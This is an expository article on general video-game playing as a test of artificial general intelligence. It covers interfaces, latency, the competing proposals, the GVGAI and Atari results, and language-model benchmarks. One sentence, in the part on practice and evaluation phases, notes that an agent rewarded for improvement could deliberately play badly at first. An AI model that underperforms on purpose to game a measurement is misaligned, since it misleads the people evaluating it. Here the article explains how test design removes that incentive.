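# General video-game playing as a test of artificial general intelligence, with a direct connection or a robot on the controller

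## The test and the ways an agent can be connected to a game

General video-game playing is a proposed test of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A computer program, the agent, has to learn and play any video game the testers choose, using only the picture, sound and controller that a human player gets. The test has to include unseen games, meaning games that were not used in the agent's training and that its developers did not prepare for.

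*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which sets out the test in roughly this form, uses "AGI" to mean a system with the same broad range of intelligence as a human being. Such a system may change itself as it learns, even drastically, but it must be able to take on a new task without a programmer rebuilding it first. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) likewise emphasizes the range of environments an agent can handle over its skill in any one of them. On this view, a program that learns to play two hundred assorted games about as well as an average teenager would count for far more than one that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else.

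Many game-playing programs work under easier conditions than controller-only play, in which the agent perceives only the game's picture and sound and acts only through inputs a person could make on the controller. Privileged information is anything a human player does not get, such as the rules as code, the game's internal state or a simulator of future moves.

### The game loop

Most video games keep running when the player does nothing, unlike a word processor, which waits for a key press. *Game Loop*, a chapter of the textbook *Game Programming Patterns*, describes the cycle that almost every game repeats. The program checks the controller, moves the game world forward by a small slice of time, draws a new picture, called a frame, and starts again. At 60 frames per second, a common rate, each cycle must finish in about 16 milliseconds.

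The program checks the controller but never waits for input. If the player presses nothing, the program treats that as the input for the frame and the game continues. A Kansas State University textbook gives the example of the Goomba, a small enemy in Nintendo's Super Mario games, which keeps walking whether or not Mario moves. Hesitating therefore has consequences in a video game that it doesn't have in untimed chess.

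Because game time advances in slices, software outside the game can also pause it between slices. The game then resumes as if no time had passed, however long the pause lasted. Researchers rely heavily on this because many of their agents are slow.

### A controller as twenty numbers

A game reads the controller as a short list of numbers on each turn of the loop. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) uses a convenient layout of 16 on/off values for the buttons and 4 coordinates for the two sticks for its game-playing model. The right-hand column below shows the values for one frame, in which the player is running to the right and pressing jump.

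| Part of the controller | Numbers | Running right and jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Directional pad | 4 on/off | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Face buttons | 4 on/off | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shoulder buttons | 2 on/off | 0, 0 |
| Triggers | 2 on/off | 0, 0 |
| Pressing down on the sticks | 2 on/off | 0, 0 |
| Start and back | 2 on/off | 0, 0 |
| Left stick, horizontal and vertical | 2 coordinates, −1 to 1 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Right stick, horizontal and vertical | 2 coordinates, −1 to 1 | 0.0, 0.0 |

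A controller with sixteen switches allows 65,536 combinations, not counting the sticks. Most games use only a small fraction of them, and an agent in an unfamiliar game has to find out which ones matter.

The layout simplifies real hardware a little. In Microsoft's documentation for its controllers, each trigger has a value from 0 to 255, so a player can half-press an accelerator, which an on/off value cannot express. Controllers also send information to the player through vibration, and *Gamepad*, the World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard for using controllers in web browsers, covers the motors that produce it. The model that Magne and colleagues trained receives only a single picture, without sound or vibration. An agent can receive less information than a person as well as more, and a fair comparison corrects for both.

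### How an agent comes to press the buttons

An agent needs some way to turn pictures into those twenty numbers. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that tracks how well it is doing. It adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In games the reward usually comes from the score. A person reads the score off the screen, while a reinforcement learner typically receives it as a separate signal, so it is unclear whether the reward counts as privileged information. The 2012 version of the test permits such a signal. Adams and colleagues would convert each game's score into a standard pleasure-or-pain signal for the contestant.

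Behaviour cloning needs no reward. Developers record people playing, pair each frame with the buttons the player was holding, and train a model to output the same buttons when it receives a similar frame. The training data doesn't indicate whether a given press was a good idea.

A vision-language model, the kind of general-purpose model behind current chatbots, takes in text and images and writes text. It can attempt a game without any training on that game because it has general knowledge and can follow written instructions. Since it produces text rather than button presses, it needs a harness, which is the software between the model and the game. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harness three jobs: choosing what to show the model, keeping a record of earlier play, and turning the model's replies into timed key presses.

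Harnesses vary in what they provide to the model. *AtariBench* (2026), a set of tests on old Atari games, uses a deliberately simple one. At each decision it sends the model instructions explaining the aim of the game and the meaning of each action, some history from the current run, the latest frame and a format for the reply. In *VISTA* (2026), the model can also keep two files of notes and look again at earlier frames, though the harness contains no trained model and only carries out requests. Zhao and colleagues go further by letting the model write short programs that monitor the screen and press keys on their own until something unexpected happens. The model no longer chooses each press while these programs run, so the test measures the model and harness together.

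The instruction block is also questionable, because Adams and colleagues want contestants to discover how a game works by trying the controls and watching the results. A page of instructions is perhaps not strictly privileged information, since people read manuals, but it removes part of what the test was supposed to measure.

### One enemy through four connections

Suppose Mario is standing still when a Goomba comes into view 180 pixels to his right, walking towards him. *An Introduction to General Game Learning*, a Stanford web page, uses 3 pixels per frame as a Goomba's speed in an example of the rules a learner would have to work out. At 60 frames per second, this Goomba reaches Mario in one second, and the player has to jump shortly before that.

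An agent connected through a **program interface** does not need to look at the picture, because software attached to the game passes it a description of the game's internal state. For grid-based puzzle games, one mode of *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) takes the layout from the game's backend and lists it as text, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". A similar entry for the Goomba would give its type, position and speed. The agent would not have to work out that the brown shape is an object, that it moves, and perhaps that it is an enemy. Depending on the interface, the entry could appear before the Goomba is on the screen.

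*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI's agent for Dota 2, a team battle game, could read the remaining health of every unit in sight at once, while a person would have to click on the units one by one. The agent could also choose an ability and a target directly, without moving a mouse. Some interfaces add a forward model, a working copy of the game in which the agent can try moves before making them. Canaan and colleagues compare this to giving a chess player spare boards during a match. In a Mario game, an agent with a forward model could play out the next second a dozen times, jumping at a different moment in each, and then use whichever version kept Mario alive.

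A program interface does not determine whether the game waits for the agent to respond. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that read text descriptions of the game while it keeps running. What an agent perceives and how long it has to respond are separate choices. The remaining connections change the time allowed but keep what the agent perceives roughly the same.

In digitally connected play, the agent receives frames as data and sends button presses to the game as signals. In paused play, the game stops while the agent computes its next action. *VideoGameBench* (2025) includes a version in which the emulator, the program that imitates an old console, pauses during this computation. Magne and colleagues get a similar effect on commercial games by intercepting the system clock, so they control when the game advances.

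If the game pauses while the agent chooses an action, the agent gets time to think that a human player doesn't have. It can spend a minute working out that a brown shape is a Goomba while the Goomba stays 180 pixels away. The usual defence of pausing is that it separates the quality of a decision from the speed of the computer making it, which is a reasonable aim. Schaul and colleagues nonetheless preferred to let the environment keep running, because slowness then carries a natural penalty that depends on the game.

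Pausing the game can also prevent an agent from reacting to what happens between pauses. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for vision-language models that stops the game once per second of play. At each stop, the model replies with five lists of actions, one for each fifth of the next second. If the game stops just as the Goomba appears, the model has to plan the whole encounter from recent pictures. It might do nothing for the first three lists and jump in the fourth, when the Goomba should be between 72 and 36 pixels away. If the Goomba turns round in the meantime, the model can't respond until the next stop. The people in the same experiment played at 60 frames per second and could change their minds at any point.

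**Frames and button signals in real time.** In real-time play, the game keeps running while the agent computes, so response time matters. This is the delay between something appearing on the screen and the agent's reaction reaching the game. Pan and colleagues measure most of this delay as the "action age", A = tₐ − tₒ, where tₒ is the moment the agent observes the game and tₐ is the moment its action takes effect. Response time can be longer than the action age because an enemy may appear just after the agent's latest observation and go unseen until the next one.

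A small network that takes a tenth of a second to respond loses 6 frames. The Goomba moves 18 pixels in that time, which leaves Mario plenty of time to jump. Zhao and colleagues report a median of 6.1 seconds per call for GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, on a low reasoning setting. The game draws 366 frames in that time, so a command to jump that was correct for the frame the model saw arrives more than five seconds after the Goomba has walked into Mario. A harness that allows one action per call also limits the agent to about one action every six seconds. In the set-up of Pan and colleagues, the last control stays active until the next one arrives, so if Mario was running right, he continues and runs into the Goomba.

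*Realtime-Bench* (2026) compromises between pausing the game while the model thinks and letting it run. It advances the game clock for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model writes, so long deliberation still uses up game time, but the speed of the hardware doesn't affect the result.

Real-time digital play is much closer to a person's situation, but some differences remain. The agent gets an exact copy of each frame, with no glare or blind spot, and Canaan and colleagues point out that a program working from pixels can judge on-screen distances more accurately than a person. Because it doesn't need muscles to press buttons, it can hold one for exactly one frame or change all sixteen at once, which a person can't do. A strict reading of "inputs a person could make" would rule some of this out, unless the testers add limits on speed and precision.

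In physically actuated play, a machine moves a real controller, usually with a camera pointed at the screen. This adds steps between the Goomba appearing and the agent's response reaching the game. The display lights up, the camera captures an image, and a computer finds the game screen in it and straightens it. The agent then picks an action, motors push the stick or the button, and contacts inside the controller close in time for the game's next check. Each tenth of a second this takes brings the Goomba another 18 pixels closer, and the image that reaches the agent may be blurred or badly lit.

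A robot on the controller in principle gives the agent nothing that a person lacks, but builders tend to add some help. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) displays square black-and-white markers around the game's picture: four at the corners show the agent where the screen is, and two at the side encode the reward. These markers are privileged information, even though they arrive through the camera, because a person finds the screen unaided and has to work out from the game itself whether things are going well.

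## The proposals and the argument from playing any game to general intelligence

The 2012 version of the test came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where researchers tried to agree on a road map to AGI. Adams and colleagues describe seven scenarios that could serve as milestones. One is the game test, called General Video-Game Learning. Others include a preschool for AI systems, a school reading course and a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

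In the game scenario, the agent plays under controller-only conditions but also receives the score as a pleasure-or-pain signal. The interface is the same for every game. The goal is to learn and succeed at a wide range of games, rather than to reach human level at any particular one. Testers record the scores and how long the agent takes to learn each game and to win or advance in it.

Adams and colleagues thought even Pong, the 1970s game in which two paddles knock a dot back and forth, might be too hard to start with, so testers might have to write something simpler. The hardest games they proposed were 3D games such as Tomb Raider and Half-Life. They expected the harder games to test long-term strategy as well as vision, because a player often has to work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward.

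The scenario doesn't specify whether "controller input" means a signal sent by software or a thumb moving a stick. The same article describes separate robot and virtual versions of the preschool, but doesn't make this distinction for games. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015) explicitly choose the direct connection in *General Video Game Playing as a Benchmark for Human-Competitive AI*, where an emulator feeds picture and sound to the agent and accepts signals from simulated input devices. *An Introduction to General Game Learning* describes a similar arrangement, in which the agent receives a video feed and sends mouse or controller commands. Google DeepMind (2026) says its agent SIMA sees what a player would see and uses ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, without access to source code. It is unclear who first split the test into a directly connected version and one with a robot on the controller.

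### Which games, and how much each one counts

A test of "any game" needs a rule for choosing games, because nobody can run them all. Schaul and colleagues start from a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game with its scoring rule. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, and the total, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

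The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. If one game takes 1,000 bits to describe and another takes 1,010, the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much, although ten bits is barely more than one letter of program text. Schaul and colleagues defend giving the most credit for what are presumably the easiest tasks. They argue that complex games are much more numerous than simple ones, so the complex ones still carry substantial weight as a group. They also think a general agent ought to manage most simple environments, and mention the cliché of the mathematical genius who can't tie his shoes. A game with simple rules isn't always easy, as with Go, whose rules fit in a few lines.

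Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. The formula also leaves out how long the agent takes to think. Schaul and colleagues therefore replace K with the length of the game's description plus the logarithm of its running time. With logarithms to base 2, doubling a game's running time halves its weight. The testers write games in a special description language, draw them at random so that simple ones come up more often, and average the agent's scores. They can stop at any time, and each game they add improves the estimate.

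Many games drawn this way would be trivial or impossible. Schaul and colleagues answer that these games hardly affect the ranking, since every competent agent solves the trivial ones and every agent fails the impossible ones. That seems right, but the test could require a lot of games. If one game in a hundred separates two agents, the testers have to run about 10,000 games to get 100 useful results. Even those 100 games might not test anything people care about.

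Adams and colleagues had a related concern that the Legg–Hutter definition doesn't address the "human-level" part of human-level AGI. People are good at many things, but their abilities are biased towards the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and nobody has formally described those environments.

Ying and colleagues propose human games as a substitute for that missing description. Their "Multiverse of Human Games" contains every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, including games that nobody has made yet. Each game's weight depends on how likely people are to create and spread it. For example, a game in which the player scores by pressing a button on every prime-numbered frame has a very short program, so it would get a large weight in the Legg–Hutter formula. Hardly anyone would make or play it, so its weight in the Multiverse is close to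 zero.

Ying and colleagues trust human taste because they see play as a form of preparation. Children and many animals practise skills through play, and people build games out of real activities such as managing resources, deceiving rivals or finding their way around. People also tend to drop games that are too easy or too hard to learn, which filters the games that survive. The researchers conclude that the whole collection of games contains, in concentrated form, the skills people need in the world.

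This argument reasonably supports weighting games by human interest, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the library is complete. Ying and colleagues cite studies that associate game play with better attention and spatial reasoning. These studies suggest that games exercise those abilities, but they provide little evidence about abilities that games leave out. Enjoyment also seems likely to skew the selection. Adams and colleagues' practical goal is a system that could learn most of the jobs people do for pay. Much of that work isn't fun, which is partly why employers pay people to do it.

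In *Which games are useful for testing artificial general intelligence?*, Togelius (2016) also prefers games made for people, for reasons of game design. He argues that much of the fun in a game comes from learning it while playing, so a game that is well designed for people is probably also a better test of learning. He also wants the test to include many games, to require a broad range of mental skills, and preferably to use games the developers don't know in advance. With a single game, developers can too easily fill their program with tricks that work nowhere else. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, he and his colleagues later proposed choosing the games by popularity. An agent would have to win the top 100 games on Steam, a store for PC games, or on Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them and in roughly the time a person would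 take.

| Proposal | Source of the games | Treatment of learning | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | A wide range, some unknown to the developers | Testers record the time to learn and to win or advance | No fixed pass mark |
| Schaul and colleagues | Random draws from a game description language | A practice phase, then a phase that counts | None needed, since the score is absolute or ranks agents against each other |
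| Lehman and Miikkulainen | An unannounced, varied selection from existing games | The agent must finish games "efficiently", with no stated limit | Average rank better than half of the human players |
| Ying and colleagues | Representative samples of games people would make and enjoy | The same playing budget as a person | A typical human player |

### From a varied sample to general intelligence

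Lehman and Miikkulainen come closest to stating the whole argument. They wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass as human in conversation, because the winning chatbots mostly relied on prepared conversational tricks. Their case for games runs roughly as follows:

1. Video games, taken together, call on nearly every mental ability that people have.
2. The testers choose a varied sample of games and don't announce it beforehand.
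3. No narrow method can do as well as people do on such a sample.
4. An agent that does as well as people on it therefore has human-level general intelligence.

There are good reasons to accept the claim about diversity. Text adventures require a player to understand language, puzzle games require an internal model of how things work, and modern role-playing games add navigation and scripted social encounters. Lehman and Miikkulainen would even count computerized intelligence tests as games. That makes the claim easier to defend, but only by broadening the word "game" to cover almost any task that can be done on a screen.

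The games in an actual test will be less diverse than games as a whole. In 2016 Togelius conceded that none of the three main collections then in use, including the General Video Game AI competition he had helped to create, tested language understanding, story comprehension or emotional reasoning. Ying and colleagues write that their first hundred games are mostly casual games that people learn quickly, and cover only a small region of the Multiverse. An agent could do well on any of these collections and still lack abilities that its success is supposed to demonstrate.

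To people who object that games leave out some ability, such as creativity or intuition, Schaul and colleagues reply that the games test it implicitly to the extent that it helps an agent win. This argument holds only if the sample includes games in which the ability makes a difference. Testers would learn very little about creativity from a hundred reflex games, however hard the games were.

Keeping the sample secret prevents developers from knowing which games will be on the test, but a system may still have been trained on those games. Lehman and Miikkulainen draw their secret selection from the existing library of games, so a developer with enough computing power could in principle train on the entire library. That would have been far-fetched in 2015, but it is less so for models trained on a large part of the internet, which no doubt includes many written guides to popular games. Ying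 and colleagues point out that companies often don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't verify which games it covers.

New games are the obvious remedy, and Ying and colleagues use a language model and human reviewers to produce adaptations of popular games and novel variants. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) proposes changing a game's rules during play. The agent would get no warning, no earlier data and no working model of the new rules. For example, coins might start to hurt the player halfway through a level. Preparing for the published version of the game would then be of limited use, although an agent could still prepare for sudden changes in general. This may not be cheating, because learning to cope with surprises is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

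### A bundle of specialists

In programming, a "switch statement" picks one of several branches depending on some value. A developer could do the same on a large scale by writing a separate program for each task and adding a selector that starts the right one. The result might look general from outside. Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach and acknowledge it as an obvious risk of any test made up of a long list of tasks.

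Lehman and Miikkulainen answer that games are too varied for anyone to cover them all like this. The strength of that answer depends on how many games the testers draw. Suppose a bundle has a good program for 90% of the games in the pool, and the testers pick 20 at random. The chance that it can handle all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the bundle covers 99% of the pool, the chance rises to about 82%. A secret sample therefore protects well against a small bundle but rather poorly against a very large one, unless the testers also add games that didn't exist when the developers built the bundle.

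If the games are new, the bundle can't contain a program for each one. It might have one program for platform games and another for racing games, but the platform program would have to work out each new game's buttons, enemies and goals, which takes a fair amount of learning. Adams and colleagues make a similar point about their wider set of tasks, many of which involve learning and generalization. They write that even if the system is a big switch, the programs it switches between could handle a great deal of learning. They don't rule out that human intelligence is something like this.

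That reply seems mostly right. A bundle that keeps succeeding at unfamiliar kinds of game is hard to dismiss just because it has parts. The objection remains serious if the test uses a fixed list of games or if every "new" game belongs to a familiar genre.

### What happened with chess

Many researchers once made a similar argument about chess, expecting that human-level play would require human-level AI or at least produce insights that carried over to other problems. But IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and its method was of little use for general AI. Adams and colleagues liken adapting such a system for each new kind of task to performing brain surgery on a person each time. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) notes that neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a human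 champion at Go, could play even checkers without retraining.

Developers could design a chess program around one game whose rules had been known for centuries, and general video-game playing removes that advantage. Even so, the history of chess casts doubt on the claim that no narrow method can cover a varied sample of games. The experts who thought chess needed general intelligence knew the game well and couldn't think of a shortcut, but one existed. The claim about varied games likewise rests on people not having thought of a narrow method that would work.

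*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* extends the complaint to collections of video games. Programs succeeded at the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, and general intelligence didn't follow. This precedent is more damaging than chess because the Atari games differ considerably from one another. But they were a fixed and public set, and Togelius observed that each of Google DeepMind's well-known Atari networks could play only the game it had trained on. The Atari results are therefore strong evidence against relying on variety alone as a safeguard, but much weaker evidence against combining variety with games the agent has never seen.

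Another reading of the chess story is that people stop counting a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine solves it. Schaul and colleagues see this pattern in the near-consensus after Kasparov's defeat that chess must not require intelligence after all, since a simple search and a large database had been enough. Lehman and Miikkulainen would let organizers revise the test when a shortcut appears, because measuring human-level intelligence matters more than keeping the original rules. That is sensible, but sceptics could then dismiss any success as a shortcut. Organizers could make this harder by writing down beforehand what would count as one, for example a separate program for each game.

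### What "any game" can reasonably mean

No person plays every game well. Someone who is excellent at shooters may be very bad at rhythm games, and many intelligent adults can't finish the first level of a hard platform game. If "any game" means every game, humans would fail the test, even though they are supposed to set its standard.

Lehman and Miikkulainen avoid this by basing the pass mark on average ranks. The testers rank all the players on each game and average each player's ranks. An agent reaches human level if its average rank is better than those of half the people. The table below gives an example with four invented people and one agent on four games, where 1 is the best rank.

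| Player | Platform game | Racing game | Puzzle game | Story adventure | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.0 |
| **Agent** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.25 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 |

The agent passes because its average rank of 3.0 is better than those of two of the four people, Ben and Dev. But it also came last in half the games, and because ranks ignore margins, it may have scored nothing in the puzzle game and the story adventure. Two specialist programs and a selector could produce this result, which is a problem for a test meant to exclude such systems.

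A minimum for each game would help, but it has to be lenient. A rule that nobody may come last would fail Chloe and Dev as well as the agent. A better minimum would be something nearly everyone manages, such as finishing the first level within an hour. It also matters which people the agent is compared with, and Lehman and Miikkulainen leave this open. Beating half of the people who bought a difficult game and stuck with it is much harder than beating half of a random group of adults, some of whom have never held a controller.

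The 100-game benchmark that Togelius and colleagues propose is stricter. Few people could probably win all 100 games, so an agent that did would probably be more broadly skilled than any individual player. Passing would be impressive, but failing five of the games wouldn't show much, since most people would fail more.

### Playing a game and learning it

A high score shows that an agent can play a game, but not how it acquired that skill. One agent might reach level ten after three hours with a game unlike anything it has encountered, while another might reach the same level because its developers trained it on that game for months. Only the first agent has shown the ability that the test is meant to measure.

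Schaul and colleagues deal with part of this by dividing the agent's time on each game into two phases. The agent first practises, and its scores during practice don't count. When it decides it is ready, it switches permanently to the evaluation phase, and the testers reset the game. Schaul and colleagues considered rewarding improvement instead, but saw that an agent could cheat by playing badly on purpose at the start. Ignoring practice scores removes that incentive and lets an agent explore without its mistakes lowering its score. However, testers still can't tell whether the agent already knew the game, and a quick learner gets no more credit than a slow one who learns within the time limit. Testers need unseen games to solve the first problem, and the record of learning time that Adams and colleagues ask for to solve the second.

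How much time to allow is a matter of judgement. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, the university's summary of the paper by Togelius and colleagues, suggests perhaps tens of hours, about what a skilled person would need. Togelius wrote that each of the early Atari networks had trained on more than a month of game time. The program that trained them could learn many games, but each network could play only one, so it matters whether testers are examining the network or the program.

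Popular Science stresses that human players also bring years of experience with objects and situations like those in the games. It would be odd to forbid an agent any background knowledge when its human rivals have so much. A fair rule might ban preparation for the particular game and limit the time spent in it, but allow general knowledge. That would still leave a large imbalance if the agent had trained on more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Ying and colleagues want comparisons with people who have the same level of experience, but it is unclear what would count as the same level for a person and a model.

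### Whether a pass is necessary or sufficient

Failing the test doesn't prove that something lacks general intelligence, since a blind person would fail most of it, as would anyone who couldn't move their fingers quickly. There is a stronger case that passing is necessary for human-level AGI as Adams and colleagues use the term, because a system with the full breadth of human mental abilities should be able to learn a new game about as well as ordinary people do. According to NYU Tandon's summary, a system that can't handle an unfamiliar game in a controlled, simplified setting is also unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. This is plausible if the system fails because it can't learn the rules, but much less so if it understands the game and presses the button half a second late.

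Researchers disagree more about whether passing would be enough to show general intelligence. Lehman and Miikkulainen think that success on a large and diverse set of games, under human constraints, would indicate a wide range of human-level abilities. *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) requires more. Playing every arcade game perfectly wouldn't be enough, but an AI that could play almost any video game and also create a wide variety of them would be intelligent "by any reasonable standard". Togelius and Yannakakis, in *General General Game AI*, similarly complain that research on general intelligence in games has concentrated on only one way of applying intelligence to games, which is playing them. Scores on existing games don't measure a designer's ability to come up with a problem worth solving, because a player only has to find a good solution to a problem that somebody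 else has set.

Scientific American describes a related proposal, the Gardner test, in which an AI must play any game and follow any new set of rules exactly, and fails if it breaks a single rule. Video games don't test whether an agent can follow rules this way, because the program enforces them and an illegal move usually does nothing. An agent could therefore become an excellent player without reliably following written instructions, a skill that matters a good deal in most jobs.

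Schaul and colleagues respond to the objection that intelligence needs a body by suggesting games set in detailed 3D worlds, where the agent has to connect what it sees with the movements of a virtual body. This covers some of what people mean by embodiment, though the agent never handles physical objects. Adams and colleagues kept the coffee-making robot as a separate scenario. They would call a system "almost there" only if it did well on tasks covering about 90% of their list of human abilities, across several of the scenarios.

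## Competitions and learning experiments on collections of arcade games

The first controlled attempts at general video-game playing used small two-dimensional games in the style of the 1970s and 1980s. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition kept its games secret from the entrants, but gave their programs a list of the objects on the screen and usually a simulator. Experiments on Atari games came closer to controller-only play, since most programs received the screen image and chose joystick positions. But those games were famous, and the programs could practise each one for weeks or years.

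### A competition with secret games

The idea for the competition came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. In *General Video Game Playing*, Levine, Congdon and colleagues modelled it on an existing board-game contest, in which programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical language and have to work out how to win. They wanted an equivalent for arcade games, where a player has to decide quickly and can't fully predict what will happen. They considered these games a sensible middle level of difficulty, harder than simple board games but much easier to work with than human-like robots.

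Their plan left open whether a program would get the screen image or a list of objects, whether it would see the whole level or only a first-person view, and whether it would have a simulator. A contest with images and no simulator would have been fairly close to controller-only play. The organisers began with object lists, whole levels and a simulator, the combination that gave programs the most help.

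They also needed an easy way to make new games, because a game is no longer secret once it has been used. In the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), a game is a short text file with four parts. One part lists the kinds of object and how each behaves, such as chasing the player. Another gives the effect of each collision, for example that a key disappears when the player's character touches it. A third sets the conditions for winning or losing. The last matches each kind of object to a text character, so that a designer can draw a level as a grid of letters. VGDL can express rough versions of Pac-Man, Sokoban and Lunar Lander, though it leaves out some of the finer details of two-dimensional games.

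*The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, by Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, describes the first contest, which had 30 games of five levels each. Entrants could study ten of the games and submit their programs to a server that ran another ten without revealing them. The last ten games stayed secret and decided the result. Each program played each of their levels ten times, for a total of 500 plays.

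A program received the position of every object and its broad category, such as collectable item, door or computer-controlled character, but not the VGDL rules. The exact type was only a number, so the program had to find out, for example, whether characters of type 7 were friendly or dangerous. It had 40 milliseconds to choose each move. A reply that took between 40 and 50 milliseconds counted as doing nothing, and a slower one disqualified the program from that play.

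The winner was OLETS, by Adrien Couëtoux. During its 40 milliseconds, OLETS tries out sequences of actions in the simulator and arranges them in a tree. It credits each branch with the score it led to, tries promising branches more often, and then plays the first action it has tried most. It learns nothing from one play to the next, which Couëtoux considered its biggest weakness.

| Program | Wins on the public games | Wins on the server's hidden games | Wins on the final secret games |
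|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 80% | 48% | 51% |
| JinJerry, the runner-up | 66% | 28% | 43% |
| The organisers' sample tree search | 54% | 22% | 32% |
| Random moves | 10% | 8% | 16% |

The best entry therefore lost about half of its plays. The leading programs also did much worse on the hidden games than on the public ones, which suggests that entrants had fitted their programs to the games they could see, although the hidden games may also have been harder. OLETS finished outside the top ten on two of the secret games, and on one of those the random player came second. In Camel Race, one of the server's hidden games, the player has to reach the finish before the other runners. A program built around path-finding came first. OLETS did badly, probably because the reward comes long after the moves that earn it and its search didn't look that far ahead.

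These scores measure search at least as much as learning, because a program with a simulator can find a good move without understanding the game. Lehman and Miikkulainen objected to giving agents a simulator at all.

The organisers ran further contests, and *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) lists the winners up to 2018. YOLOBOT, which won four of the eight single-player contests, contains several sub-programs and a decision-maker that chooses which of them should play. This design resembles the "big switch statement" that worried Adams and colleagues, but YOLOBOT had to choose in games its developers had never seen, so keeping the games secret evidently did not prevent a collection of methods from winning.

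### What happened without the simulator

In 2017 the organisers added a learning track with no simulator. Each program had five minutes to practise on three levels of each game, then the organisers tested it on two more levels. The winner used a basic form of Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation.

The 2018 rules were much easier. There were only three games, all public, and entrants could train for as long as they liked on two levels of each. The other three levels of each game were secret. One group submitted the only two entries. The winner averaged −0.7, 0 and 2.3 points on the secret levels of the three games, against −0.1, 0 and 2.3 for random moves. OLETS, which could still use its simulator, averaged 31.1, 0.7 and 8.8.

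Two entries are weak evidence of what learning methods could have achieved with more effort, but the organisers' own neural networks also had trouble. One scored 61.5 on a secret level of the first game, beating OLETS, but only −1 and 0.3 on the other two secret levels. Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that the level it did well on closely resembled one it had trained on. It had failed to transfer its skill to new levels of the same game, which is a far smaller step than moving to a new game.

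### The same games for language models

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the competition's games into a test for language models. Before every move, the model receives the rules in plain English, advice on strategy, a map made of text characters, and the coordinates of the objects. The game waits until the model replies with one action.

This roughly reverses the 2014 arrangement, in which programs had a simulator but no rules. By default the model doesn't see its earlier moves either, so it can't learn about the game by playing it. The test therefore measures how well the model applies written rules rather than how well it discovers them.

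GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played all 118 games. It won about 10% of the time and never won on 477 of the 540 levels. Nine models then played six of the games, with 25 plays per game. The table compares two of the stronger ones with OLETS and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that Li and colleagues trained without adjusting its settings.

| Game | Gemini-3-flash | DeepSeek-r3.2 | OLETS | PPO |
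|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 80% | 28% | 100% | 64% |
| Boulderdash | 0% | 0% | 56% | 0% |
| Escape | 96% | 60% | 68% | 12% |
| Sokoban, computer-generated levels | 68% | 56% | 24% | 12% |
| Sokoban, levels designed by people | 4% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Zelda | 76% | 64% | 76% | 8% |
| All six | 54% | 39% | 54% | 16% |

Gemini-3-flash and OLETS each won 81 of their 150 plays. OLETS did far better in Boulderdash, where the player digs through large levels while avoiding fast enemies and falling boulders, but Gemini-3-flash did better in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes in which one careless push can make the level impossible. The models' longest run of moves with no effect, such as walking into a wall, averaged 137 in the plays they lost and 14 in the plays they won. Li and colleagues gave six of the models a history of recent play, which they had otherwise lacked, and found no statistically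 significant change.

The tie isn't evidence of how well the models play in real time. Li and colleagues estimate that o3-mini, another of the nine models, takes about 36 seconds per move, which is as long as 900 of the original competition's 40-millisecond turns. The games weren't unseen either, because Aliens, Boulderdash, Sokoban and Zelda had all been in the public set since 2014. VGDL can be used to generate new games indefinitely, but these experiments used existing ones. AI companies have also released much stronger models since, so the zeros in Boulderdash shouldn't count as evidence about what current models can do.

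### The Arcade Learning Environment

The other line of work began with games that already existed. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) described software they had built to connect a program to an emulated Atari 2600, a console for which companies had made more than 500 games. They argued that a test of general ability needs varied games that are interesting enough to resemble real problems and that come from independent designers, so that researchers can't shape them to suit their own methods.

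The console has only 128 bytes of working memory and a screen of 160 by 210 pixels. The joystick has nine positions and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. The software gives the program each frame and reports any change in the score as a reward. It can run a game at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times normal speed, and can save a game and return to it later.

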